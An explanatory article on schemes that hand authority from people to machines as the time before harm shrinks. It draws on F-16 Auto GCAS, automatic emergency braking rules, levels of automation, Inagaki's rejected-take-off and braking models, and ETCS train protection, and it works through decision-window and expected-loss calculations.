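# Delegating authority to machines according to the time left before harm

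## Decision time and degrees of machine authority

Some safety systems give a machine more authority as the time left to prevent harm shrinks. With a minute left, the machine only informs a person. Later it warns them, then it acts unless they object, and in the last seconds it may act alone. Engineers have built such systems for trains, aircraft, cars, medical devices and missile defence, and most follow rules fixed in advance.

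The F-16 fighter has an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). On 5 May 2016 a trainee pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over the southwestern United States. According to Thuloweit, in *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the trainee came round to hear the instructor calling "recover" on the radio, and by then the aircraft had already begun to right itself. Jalopnik's *Watch An F-16 Save The Life Of Its Unconscious Pilot* reports that the jet passed 10,800 feet with its nose 55 degrees below the horizon, and that just under two seconds later, at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, Auto GCAS took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft still sank to 4,370 feet before it climbed. The recovery therefore used about 4,400 feet, and the aircraft would have hit the ground if the same manoeuvre had begun at 4,370 feet.

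Auto GCAS continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain, and the autopilot starts the recovery when the path touches the terrain profile. According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, the system first prompts the pilot to pull up, takes temporary control if the pilot does not respond, and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path.

All of this depends on a rule that uses an estimate of the remaining time to set what the machine may do. The rule needs a definition of remaining time and a scale of authority, both of which are less obvious than they seem.

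### The decision window

The time to impact, the estimated time until harm occurs if nobody acts, is the easiest quantity to compute. Road regulators call it time to collision. UNECE's *Regulation No 131 of the Economic Commission for Europe* (2014), which covers automatic emergency braking on trucks and buses, defines it as the distance to the target divided by the relative speed of the two vehicles. *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) uses essentially the same formula for cars and vans. The calculation assumes that the vehicle and the target keep their present speeds, and it leaves out how long the vehicle takes to stop.

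What matters for authority is the last effective moment, the latest time at which a given action still prevents the harm. It always comes before impact. The decision window is the time between detecting the hazard and that moment, or put another way:

decision window = time to impact − time the action needs

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 60 m ahead, on a road where it can brake at 8 m/s². The time to impact is 60/20 = 3 s. The braking distance is v²/2a = 400/16 = 25 m, so braking must start at least 25 m before the obstacle. The car covers the first 35 m in 1.75 s, which is the decision window. The "time the action needs" is 1.25 s, the time the car would take to cover the last 25 m at its present speed. The stop itself takes 2.5 s because the car slows down as it brakes. A driver who needs 1.5 s to get the brakes on has 0.25 s to spare. One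 who needs 2 s hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, which is a much milder crash than one at 20 m/s.

The window depends on road conditions and speed, so the time to impact alone does not determine it. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the same car still has 3 s to impact, but its window shrinks to 0.5 s. At 30 m/s and 60 m on the dry road, the time to impact is 2 s and the window is 0.125 s. A threshold set at a fixed time to collision therefore leaves the driver with different windows at different speeds. Auto GCAS avoids this by computing the recovery itself. In the 2016 case, according to Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F 16 Pilot*, the system assumed that the engine would stay in full afterburner and the pilot would stay unconscious. Both assumptions raised the altitude it needed, so it began the recovery higher than usual.

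Writing about aviation, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) call the decision window "available reaction time", the true time left to react given the actual flight conditions and an assumed recovery manoeuvre. Their study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, is about bringing Auto GCAS to light aircraft.

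### What a person needs

A person has to notice the hazard, understand it, decide and move within the time left before harm. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives the example of an engine failure during the take-off run, close to the speed at which the pilot must either stop or commit to flying. The pilot has 1 or 2 seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, judge whether it warrants stopping and pull back the throttles.

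Regulators have tried to put figures on each part of a driver's response. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, uses a model of a "competent and careful" driver as a benchmark for when another car cuts in. The model takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk, another 0.75 s to start braking, and 0.6 s more to reach full braking of 7.6 m/s². *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested the model on 38 real near-crashes, reconstructing each event from video and radar and replacing the real driver's braking with the model's. The model generally braked later than the real drivers had, and it crashed in three of the events. A second model in the same regulation braked much earlier than the drivers did.

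The real drivers may look better in that comparison than drivers in general would, because the sample included only near-crashes, in which the driver avoided a collision, and excluded drivers whom the database marked as distracted. The sounder conclusion is that a regulation cannot treat human reaction time as a constant. The unconscious F-16 trainee could not have reacted within any time the aircraft could have allowed. Airman Magazine reports that Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician who reviewed the Air Force's accident data in 2003, found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots either reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or could not react at all.

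A person who responds quickly can still miss a necessary step. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, describes the Boeing 757 that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. When the ground-proximity alarm sounded, the pilot immediately pulled up and applied maximum thrust, but did not retract the speed brakes, which the crew had extended earlier to descend faster. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract them automatically could have prevented the crash.

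LeClair and colleagues report a rough scale that the US Air Force's flight-test community uses to rate a manoeuvre's risk by how much time it leaves the crew to react. Test teams treat a manoeuvre that leaves more than 8 s as routine. They class the risk as medium below 4 s and high below 2.5 s, and below 1.5 s they require a well-tested automatic recovery system. These figures apply to alert, highly trained crews flying a planned manoeuvre, and nobody has statistically validated the crash probabilities attached to them. LeClair and colleagues judge that automatic recovery with 4 to 10 s left would be acceptable for a disoriented civilian pilot.

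Machines can react faster than people, but a machine that acts early may intervene when a person is already responding. In the car example, a driver who needs 1.5 s to react and has not noticed the obstacle after 0.25 s can no longer stop in time. A machine with instant brakes could wait another 1.5 s and still stop. During that time, though, it cannot distinguish a driver who has not noticed the obstacle from one who is already moving a foot to the pedal. If it brakes for the second driver, it produces a nuisance activation, which is an action taken when the operator was already handling the hazard. (A false activation is an action taken when there was no hazard.) After enough nuisance activations, people switch the system off, which both braking regulations name as an outcome to avoid. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the same point from work on ACAS X, a newer collision-avoidance system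 for aircraft. A design that alerted pilots all the time would be perfectly safe in theory, but a system also has to suit daily operations. Designers therefore set the handover threshold, the remaining time at which authority passes from person to machine, as close to the last effective moment as they think is safe.

### Ten levels of automation

The usual scale of machine authority comes from underwater robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how an operator and a computer could jointly control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms, and drew up ten levels of automation. The table paraphrases the version Inagaki uses, including a level 6.5 that Inagaki and two colleagues added in 1997.

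| Level | What the machine does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follows it or not |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion after a yes | **Approve** |
| 6 | Waits a limited time, then acts | **Veto** |
| 6.5 | Announces the action and carries it out at once | No veto |
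| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | No veto |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | No veto |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines | No veto |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | No veto |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is the most important on the scale. According to Inagaki's 2003 chapter, the human has final authority only up to level 5. A person can still veto the machine's action at level 6, but the machine goes ahead if they do not respond, whereas at level 5 it waits for their approval. This difference matters little when an attentive operator has ample time, but it decides the outcome when the operator is unconscious, overloaded or late. Inagaki places Auto GCAS at level 4 while it is only warning and at level 6 when it takes over. A level 5 version would have waited for approval, and the trainee would have died.

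Level 6.5 is for emergencies in which even a short wait would be too long. The machine announces what it is about to do, to avoid surprising the operator, and then acts without waiting for an answer.

Sheridan's scale has no level for an action that begins at once but can still be interrupted, such as emergency braking in a car, which the driver can cancel by steering or pressing the accelerator hard. A single number can also hide differences between a machine's functions. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later proposed scoring four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) on airliners does the first two almost entirely by itself, but it only recommends a climb or descent, which the pilot then flies. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*,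 objects that Sheridan's levels describe the relation between person and machine but leave out how large a task the machine has and what resources it may use. The levels don't distinguish, for example, a veto over one turn of a drone from a veto over its whole mission.

### Sharing, trading and the loop

A person and a machine can share authority or trade it. When they share it, both work on the same function at the same time. Power steering extends the driver's strength, a lane-keeping system relieves the driver by adding a little torque at the wheel, and cruise control splits the job, with the machine holding the speed while the driver steers. When they trade authority, only one of them is responsible for the function at a time, and control passes back and forth. Someone must then decide when the handover happens and who triggers it.

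Time-dependent schemes mostly trade control between human and machine rather than share it, because two parties correcting the same emergency can work against each other. An entry from NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Mark Skoog of the Auto GCAS test programme as saying that an override of just 0.3 s during a recovery added hundreds of feet to the altitude lost. The designers therefore locked the pilot out of roll and yaw. Some control is still shared in pitch, where the pilot may pull harder than the autopilot, and a switch on the control stick cancels the whole manoeuvre.

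Writers on military and AI systems more often speak of a human in the loop or on the loop. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves, as at level 5. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it, as at level 6. Miller calls the two relations "approval" and "override", and notes that override may come with an agreed lag during which the machine must wait. That lag is the veto window. Miller also warns that the arrangement does not guarantee that a person can step in soon enough. A two-second veto window is of some use to an operator who has been following events but almost none to one who has just looked up, and the term "on the loop" covers both operators.

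### Three forms of the scheme

In one form, people set the machine's authority in advance, according to how fast they expect events to move. The standard example is Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system for ships. Inagaki, drawing on a 1992 report, lists a manual mode, an "automatic special" mode in which everything is automatic except that an operator must press the fire button, and a fully automated mode for attacks that leave too little time for an operator to complete the required steps. A person makes the decisive choice while there is still time to think, but that choice rests on a forecast, and the mode may be wrong for the situation that arises.

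Authority can also pass to the machine automatically at a threshold, which Inagaki calls a critical-event strategy. The designer defines an event, such as a predicted path that touches the terrain, and the machine takes over when it detects that event. Other adaptive systems respond to the operator's workload or heart rate instead. Critical-event systems are easier to build because they don't need a model of the operator, but for the same reason they reflect the operator's condition only indirectly.

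The remaining form widens the machine's authority step by step. Under UNECE's regulation for trucks and buses, the system must first warn the driver through at least one channel, such as a sound or a vibration, and then through at least two. It may brake lightly as part of the warning, but this braking may account for no more than 15 km/h or 30 per cent of the total speed reduction, whichever is higher. Emergency braking follows, but not until the time to collision has fallen to 3.0 s. Auto GCAS gives a single warning before it takes over, which places it somewhere between this form and the plain threshold.

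A warning gives a person a real chance to act only if it comes early enough before the machine does. For cars, the United Nations text of 2020 requires a warning at least 0.8 s before emergency braking, provided the system can foresee the collision that early. The model driver of Regulation 157 takes 1.15 s to start braking. A driver who learns of the danger from the latest permitted warning will therefore usually find the car already braking, so the warning serves mainly to announce the braking. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) lists a proposal that would reword the rule but keep the 0.8 s minimum.

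### Clocks compared

The amount of time in play differs widely from one field to another. Inagaki's 2005 lecture sets several warnings side by side.

| Signal | Time before impact | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-proximity caution (airliner) | about 40 to 60 s | Pilot |
| Ground-proximity warning (airliner) | about 20 to 30 s | Pilot |
| TCAS advisory to climb or descend | 15 to 35 s before closest approach | Pilot, within 5 s |
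| Collision warning (car) | a few seconds | Driver |

The lecture predates the braking regulations, under which the car now brakes by itself if the driver does not respond. Machines have generally gained the power to act where the least time is left before harm. But Inagaki's explanation depends on the operator as well as on time. An airline can train its pilots to respond to an advisory within five seconds, while nobody trains private motorists to that standard.

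All these figures measure the time to impact, so the time available to decide is shorter. A TCAS advisory that arrives 15 s before closest approach leaves 10 s for the manoeuvre if the pilot takes the full 5 s to respond. According to LeClair and colleagues, terrain-warning rules allow a reaction time of 4 to 9 s or more for a light aircraft descending at 2,000 feet per minute.

### Fixed rules and learned models

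Almost none of the systems described so far learns from data. LeClair and colleagues describe Auto GCAS as deterministic and bound by clear rules that engineers can test one by one. They list models trained on large data sets only as a possible way to choose an escape manoeuvre. TCAS applies range and altitude tests to nearby aircraft. For ACAS X, developers worked out the best advisory for each situation using a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of how an encounter may unfold by chance and by choice. People specified that model, and the resulting logic is still deterministic. Many cars combine learned and fixed components. A trained neural network picks out the vehicle or pedestrian in the camera image, and a conventional rule determines when to brake.

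In AI agents built on language models, the learned part also chooses the action, and researchers have begun to apply the older ideas to these agents. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI systems that keep computer services running, ranks the systems by the strongest action each takes without a new human decision. By that measure, a crude controller allowed to run one pre-approved repair has more authority than a sophisticated model that can only investigate. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that existing rules for transferring control, some of them designed for time-critical actions, could govern when an agent acts, asks for information, seeks authorisation or hands back control. The rules would have to allow for uncertainty about what the agent's tools will do and whether a person is available.

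*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on generative models that write, defend and attack software, comes closest to the car example. It measures time pressure by dividing the time available for a decision by the time a competent person needs to review the action. When the ratio falls below one, a person can no longer approve each action, and the designer must either grant the machine more authority or not automate the action. The paper gives more weight to whether anyone can undo the action than to time pressure.

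## When authority should pass from person to machine

A person who has no time to approve each action could still decide when to hand the whole job to a machine. The engineer William Rouse argued in 1988 that this arrangement fails when the person most needs help, because instructing and monitoring the machine take attention. In a passage that Inagaki quotes, Rouse reasons that someone with that much attention to spare could probably do the task with little or no help, while someone who badly needs help has hardly any to spare. The machine must therefore sometimes take over without being told to.

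Transferring authority to a machine according to the time left before harm conflicts with the principle of human-centred automation, which Billings and Woods set out for aviation. In their view, the human operator keeps final authority, and only the operator may decide when to transfer a function between person and machine. A design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, forbids automated systems from removing the user from command, because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and automation can fail. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic likewise requires drivers to keep their vehicles under control in all circumstances.

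Human responsibility is a weaker reason to keep authority with a person when time is very short. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, doubt that it is wise to blame an operator for not acting when no one could have acted in time, merely because the operator formally held all authority. Amy Pritchett, quoted in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, accepts that a human cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. But she calls people poor monitors, and objects to designs that require them to watch a complex system and then take over instantly in situations they rarely practise.

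Laboratory experiments from the early 1990s, which Inagaki reviews, support each side under different conditions. In one, people doing several tasks at once managed resources more efficiently when they chose for themselves when to switch on the automation. Another suggested that the computer's choice was better when the workload could rise suddenly. In a third, tired participants switched on the automation less often, even when they were supposed to use it. Rouse's argument should therefore hold when demands are abrupt or people are tired. The strength of the FAA's other reason, that machines fail, depends on how often they fail and how serious the consequences are, and Inagaki tried to settle this by calculation.

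### The rejected take-off

Every take-off has a decision speed, V1, which depends on factors such as the aircraft's weight and the runway's length. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot stops. At V1 or above, the pilot continues, climbs on the remaining power and makes an emergency landing. V1 is in effect the deadline for stopping, expressed as a speed. Mistakes in this decision have been deadly. In *Markov Decision Process Framework for Flight Safety Assessment and Management*, Balachandran and Atkins cite 97 runway overruns after rejected take-offs between 1960 and 2000, with more than 400 deaths.

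Inagaki's model begins when an engine alarm goes off. The alarm may be false. The pilot may misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure, or may hesitate to decide whether the alarm is true. Wrong and late decisions both cause losses, which vary with the situation. Inagaki compares the expected loss, given the alarm, if the pilot decides with the expected loss if the computer decides. The computer follows a fixed rule and does not learn.

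A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows where the result comes from. Suppose the aircraft is below V1 and the alarm is true with probability p. A computer that stops on every alarm makes one kind of mistake, the unnecessary stop, which costs c. A pilot recognises false alarms and avoids that cost, but hesitates with probability h, and a late decision costs D. Then:

computer's expected loss = (1 − p) × c

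pilot's expected loss = h × D

Suppose p is 0.8, c is 1 and h is 0.1. The computer's expected loss is 0.2 and the pilot's is 0.1 × D, so the pilot does better when D is below 2. Far below V1, a second of hesitation does little more than use up some runway, so D is close to zero and the pilot should decide. Just below V1, a pilot who hesitates before rejecting the takeoff starts braking above V1 and may run off the end of the runway. If D is 100 there, the pilot's expected loss is 10, fifty times the computer's.

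D passes the break-even value at some speed in between, but that speed is not fixed. If half of all alarms are false, the break-even value rises from 2 to 5 and the pilot should keep authority for longer. A pilot who hesitates half as often should also keep it for longer. The full model therefore has three regions. Inagaki proves that the pilot must have authority far below V1, the computer must have it very close to V1 if the pilot may hesitate, and the choice depends on the situation in the middle region. In a 2000 paper on the same model, Inagaki concludes that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot.

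### A better display instead of a handover

A defender of human authority could reply that the pilot hesitates because the cockpit gives poor help. The conventional alert reads "Engine failure", and the pilot has to work out that this means stopping below V1 and continuing above it. According to Inagaki's analysis, which supports part of this reply, the display has to show whether to stop or go if the pilot is to keep authority throughout.

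Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found that a display reading "Go" or "Abort" worked better than the "Engine Failure" caution. They call its weakness time-fragility, because "Abort" may be right when it appears and wrong a moment later, once the aircraft has passed V1. They argue that this may affect pilots' trust in the automation and their confidence in themselves, and they propose a display that shows how soon the advice will expire.

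Inagaki reports that in experiments by the same three researchers, also published in 1999, an improved display alone did not make decisions as accurate as they were when authority moved between people and computer. The simple model may explain this result. A clearer message makes hesitation less likely but does not rule it out, and close to V1 the loss from hesitating is so large that even a small chance of it matters.

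People may still reject a scheme that performs better. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) studied how people rated their trust in automation that can make decisions when time is short. They leave open whether people will accept the handover, even where safety requires it.

### Warning compared with acting

Inagaki and Sheridan ask the same question about cars. If the vehicle ahead brakes hard and the driver behind has not reacted, should the computer warn the driver or apply the brakes?

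Their computer makes two judgements. It first decides whether the traffic situation is unsafe. If so, it checks whether the driver is already responding, and it steps in only if it detects no response. Both judgements can be wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of preventing a crash when the situation really is unsafe and the driver really is doing nothing is:

by warning = P(computer recognises the unsafe situation) × P(computer recognises the inaction) × P(driver heeds the warning)

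by acting = P(computer recognises the unsafe situation) × P(computer recognises the inaction)

Both acting and warning require the computer to recognise an unsafe situation and an inactive driver, but a warning also requires the driver to heed it in time. Acting therefore prevents at least as many crashes as warning. Suppose the computer recognises 95 per cent of unsafe situations and 99 per cent of inactive drivers, and 70 per cent of drivers heed a warning in time. Acting prevents 0.95 × 0.99 = 94 per cent of the crashes, and warning prevents 0.94 × 0.7 = 66 per cent. Most of the crashes that remain under warning happen because drivers ignored it or responded too late.

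The computer is equally likely to make a mistake whether it warns the driver or brakes automatically, but the consequences differ. If it fails to detect that the driver is already braking, a warning annoys the driver, while automatic braking slows the car a little harder than expected. Inagaki and Sheridan think this error will be rare, because a modern car's electronics already register the brake pedal. The more serious error is to detect danger where there is none. A false warning somewhat reduces the driver's trust in the system, whereas false braking may cause the car behind to hit this one.

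They also analyse how a machine could stop a driver who is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. Under "hard protection" it temporarily ignores the driver's steering. Under "soft protection" it stiffens the wheel, but a determined driver can still turn it. Hard protection prevents the most crashes, for the same reason that braking is more effective than warning, but a mistaken judgement then blocks a safe lane change. Mistakes are also more likely here, because the computer has to infer what the driver intends from signs such as more frequent glances at the mirror.

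Driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai found that drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, even though hard protection prevented more crashes than a warning did. The simulated computer never made a mistake, so computer error cannot explain the resistance. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do but resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

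### Rare hazards and false activations

The figure of 0.94 applies only to real emergencies, which are rare. Suppose a car meets 100,000 situations in which its computer must decide whether the vehicle ahead poses a danger. In 10 of them, the danger is real and the driver is doing nothing. In the other 99,990, the road is safe and the driver is right not to brake. Suppose also that the computer mistakes a safe situation for an unsafe one once in 1,000 times.

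Automatic braking then prevents 9.4 of the 10 crashes. It also brakes unnecessarily about 99 times (99,990 × 0.001 × 0.99), or more than ten times for every crash it prevents. A system that only warns prevents 6.6 crashes and gives the same 99 false alarms, about 15 for each crash prevented. With automatic braking, unnecessary activations outnumber prevented crashes whenever the false-alarm rate is higher than about 0.95 times the share of situations that are real emergencies. For the two to be equal here, the computer could mistake a safe situation for an emergency only about once in 10,500 times.

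Braking can be the better choice even when false brakings far outnumber prevented crashes, because a crash usually does far more harm than a needless jolt. Compared with warning, braking prevents 2.8 more crashes and turns 99 false warnings into 99 false brakings. Braking is better if the harm of a crash is more than about 35 times the extra harm of a false braking over a false warning. On an empty road, a crash easily exceeds that threshold. In dense traffic, the advantage would disappear if one in 35 false brakings caused an equally bad rear-end collision.

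### The cost of waiting

Inagaki and Sheridan mention that a computer can reduce false alarms simply by collecting more information and judging at the latest possible time. In the meantime, a vehicle ahead that seemed to be stopping may turn off or speed up again. But a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond. This trade-off between the machine's accuracy and the person's time to respond is central to every scheme that ties authority to time.

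The table extends the car example with invented rates. It keeps the 10 emergencies and the computer's 0.94 chance of catching each one, but varies the time between the computer's judgement and the last moment when braking would still work.

| Time left before the last effective moment | False-alarm rate | Chance that a warned driver responds in time | Crashes prevented by warning | Crashes prevented by braking | False warnings or brakings |
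|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0.3% | 0.9 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 297 |
| 1.5 s | 0.1% | 0.7 | 6.6 | 9.4 | 99 |
| 0 s | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 9.4 | 20 |

The system should warn early and brake late, because a warning that waits for the best evidence comes too late to be useful, while braking loses nothing by waiting until the last effective moment. A system that warns at 1.5 s and brakes at 0 s prevents the same 9.4 crashes as one that brakes at 1.5 s, provided it recognises the same hazards at both times. It gives 99 false warnings but only 20 false brakings. The stepwise schemes follow this reasoning, and *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) recommends such layers for cars.

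A standard rule of decision theory gives the evidence a machine needs before it acts. If p is the probability that the hazard is real, L the loss that acting prevents and C the cost of a false activation, acting now is better than never acting when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or:

p > C / (C + L)

If a crash is 20 times as bad as a false braking, the machine should brake only if the probability of a crash is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. In the table, an alarm 3 s ahead is correct only 3 per cent of the time, so braking then would do more harm than good. An alarm 1.5 s ahead is correct 9 per cent of the time, which is above the threshold. The machine should still wait until the last moment when braking is fully effective, because an alarm is then correct 32 per cent of the time and the delay doesn't make braking less effective.

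The handover threshold should therefore equal the time the machine's own action needs, plus a margin for error. The warning has to come earlier than that, by at least the time a person needs to respond. The margin is needed because the machine only estimates the last moment at which acting would still work. In the earlier braking example, a system that assumed a dry road when the road was wet would start braking 1.25 s too late. But a larger margin makes the machine decide earlier, on weaker evidence, which causes more false activations.

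Waiting makes less sense when acting early has little downside. A light touch of the brakes has a small C, so the machine can apply it on weaker evidence, as the European truck rules allow during the warning phase.

### Where the assumptions give way

These calculations treat every probability as known and constant. Engineers can estimate detection rates from trials, but the chance that a driver heeds a warning depends on the warnings the driver has already had. After many false alarms, that chance might fall from 0.7 to 0.4, and warnings would then prevent only 38 per cent of crashes instead of 66 per cent. Inagaki (1995), in *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, added distrust of warnings to an earlier model of large plants under computer control and still found it unwise to insist on human control in every case. Distrust strengthens the case for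 automatic action over warnings, but it also tends to grow where false alarms are common, which is where automatic action has the greatest drawbacks.

Inagaki and Sheridan consider it almost impossible to find one alarm threshold that satisfies every driver, because drivers vary in skill and in how they judge risk.

Assuming that the computer's errors are independent makes little difference to the chance that it judges both the situation and the driver correctly. If it recognises 95 per cent of unsafe situations and 99 per cent of inactive drivers, that chance must lie between 94 and 95 per cent, however the errors are related. The assumption matters much more for the small chance of two errors at once. In the lane-change case, the computer may wrongly detect both an intention to change lanes and a car approaching from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan call this combination negligible if the errors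 are independent. With error rates of 5 per cent and 1 per cent, independence gives a chance of 0.05 per cent. If one faulty sensor feeds both judgements, the chance could reach 1 per cent, which is twenty times as high.

Giving machines authority in emergencies may make emergencies more common if drivers pay less attention as a result. Inagaki's 2011 paper reports that Japanese authorities feared this would happen if cars performed every emergency action, so manufacturers offered automatic braking to soften collisions, not to avoid them. Inagaki thinks the fear is exaggerated for emergency brakes. Drivers rarely see them work, gain no useful free time from a system that runs for a few seconds, and would risk their lives by relying on it, with no chance to correct a failure. The concern applies more to cruise control, because drivers use it daily and can relax while it works.

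This argument is about what a sensible driver would choose. Attention can also slip without anyone choosing, but reliance on automatic braking would have to multiply the number of emergencies almost sixfold before braking led to more crashes than warning. This estimate uses the illustrative figures of 0.6 crashes per 10 emergencies under automatic braking and 3.4 under warning, and it excludes crashes caused by false braking. An adversary who knows the threshold is a harder problem, because they can trigger false alarms at will.

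### The dispute over levels of automation

The models above compare particular actions, such as warning and braking, but much human-factors research has tried to predict how people perform at each level of automation. In 2001, for example, Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated the response to a burst steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant. The best level depended on what the designer wanted to minimise. Level 6, at which the machine waits for a veto before acting, gave the shortest expected time to finish the procedure. Level 7, at which it acts and then informs the operator, gave the lowest mental workload.

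In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question the whole approach of basing design on levels of automation, in reply to David Kaber, a researcher who had defended it. By their account, Kaber accepts that experiments on levels of automation have given inconsistent results and that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. He would keep the models because they are handy and nothing better exists, but he wants finer-grained versions. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a tool that predicts poorly is not handy in safety-critical design, and that researchers can reject a failed theory before they have a replacement.

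Jamieson and Skraaning start with a 2014 analysis by Onnasch and colleagues that pooled 18 experiments, only four of which used participants other than students. Of those four, two found no relation between the level of automation and routine performance, one found that performance fell as the level rose, and one found that performance improved. Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. The level of automation had no detectable effect on routine performance or workload, but it had a large effect on how well the operators understood the situation.

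Five experiments are too few to show that the level of automation has no effect, especially since the method treats any statistically insignificant difference as zero. However, they do show that results from students in a laboratory may not apply to control rooms and cockpits. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that the predictions may hold for simple work.

Experience in industry supports the critique. Several airlines based policies on a fixed scale of automation levels but later dropped it, because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't fit a single ranking. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone had found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, takes a more favourable view of automation that changes its role as conditions change. Its review found that such automation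 generally improved task performance, but that research was limited and designers had few guidelines for dividing functions between people and machines.

The critique does little to weaken the case for a handover near V1, which depends on a deadline and the chance of hesitation and doesn't require levels of automation. It does affect estimates such as the probability that a driver heeds a warning, which need data on human performance. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a caution from 1985 that methods for dividing work between people and machines need large amounts of such data for the conditions of each new design, and that these data will probably never exist.

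### Choosing between monitoring and override

Later models treat the handover as a series of decisions. Balachandran and Atkins designed a system that monitors a take-off and intervenes only when an override would prevent or correct a loss of control. At each step, the system either leaves control where it is or switches it between the pilot and an automatic controller, so it can also return control to the pilot.

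They use a Markov decision process, the same kind of mathematics that lies behind ACAS X. The model divides a take-off into 76,800 possible states, which record such things as speed, position on the runway, pitch, engine condition and who is in control. For each state the computer works out the value of the better option:

value of a state = highest, over the two options, of (immediate reward + γ × expected value of the next state)

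The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight future outcomes get. Unsafe states and unnecessary switches carry penalties, so the computer overrides the pilot only when the expected harm of leaving the pilot in control exceeds the penalty for interfering. The result is a fixed table with one action for each state.

The penalty for switching is useful because rapid changes of control can themselves do harm. In a 1995 experiment cited by Inagaki, a tracking task passed back and forth between person and machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted performance. But penalties need to be chosen carefully. In one version of the take-off model, a high penalty for automatic control made the system return control to the pilot immediately, while the tail was still at risk of striking the runway. Balachandran and Atkins then set a hard limit of zero on the probability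 of a tail strike, and the system kept control until the danger had passed.

A simulation tested the method on a real accident. On 20 March 2009, the crew of an Emirates Airbus A340 at Melbourne entered a take-off weight of 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9. The computed thrust was therefore too low, and the aircraft overran the runway and struck its tail before climbing away. It later landed safely. In the simulation, the aircraft gained speed so slowly that it entered a region the model treats as unsafe. The system then overrode the pilot, rejected the take-off and stopped the aircraft on the runway.

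This demonstration is useful, but it is weak evidence that an override would do better than pilots in general. Balachandran and Atkins built their simulations so that unsafe states were more likely under pilot control, and they hand-tuned the penalties to favour the pilot while keeping the system within its safety limits. They also assumed that every sensor worked. They acknowledge that a faulty instrument could make the automatic controller ineffective, in which case the model should leave the pilot in charge.

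Another approach plans for the worst case instead of using probabilities. Mballo, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications*, calculate the states from which an aircraft that has lost propulsion can still land safely, whatever gusts it meets within a set range. The edge of that set is a mathematical version of the last effective moment. Their method also allows limited time outside normal operating conditions, such as under higher structural loads, and counts each excursion toward a fixed limit. They prove that counting excursions more heavily can never enlarge the set of recoverable states. They treat pilot and autopilot as a single controller, so they do not model a handover. If a system used such a set to decide when the machine takes over, a more cautious designer would have to accept earlier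 interventions.

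## Train protection: warnings and braking in fixed steps

The European Train Control System (ETCS) works out how late a train can brake and still stop in time, and uses this to decide when to take over from the driver. Trackside equipment sends each train a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a stated point. A computer on the train, which follows fixed rules and does not learn, checks several times a second whether the train can still stop by that point. It warns the driver in stages and applies the brakes if the driver does not brake in time.

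### The braking curve

The calculation starts at the point where the train must stop and runs backwards. If the emergency brake guarantees a deceleration a, then at a distance d before that point the highest speed from which the train can still stop is:

v = √(2ad)

With a guaranteed deceleration of 0.7 m/s², this speed is 95 km/h at 500 m, 135 km/h at 1,000 m and 160 km/h at 1,411 m. These speeds trace a parabola, but the EU railway agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) explains that the real curve joins several such arcs, because deceleration varies with speed and slope. If the train only has to slow down, the curve ends at the lower speed.

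The brakes also take time to reach full force, and a person takes time to react, so:

stopping distance = v × (reaction time + brake build-up time) + v²/2a

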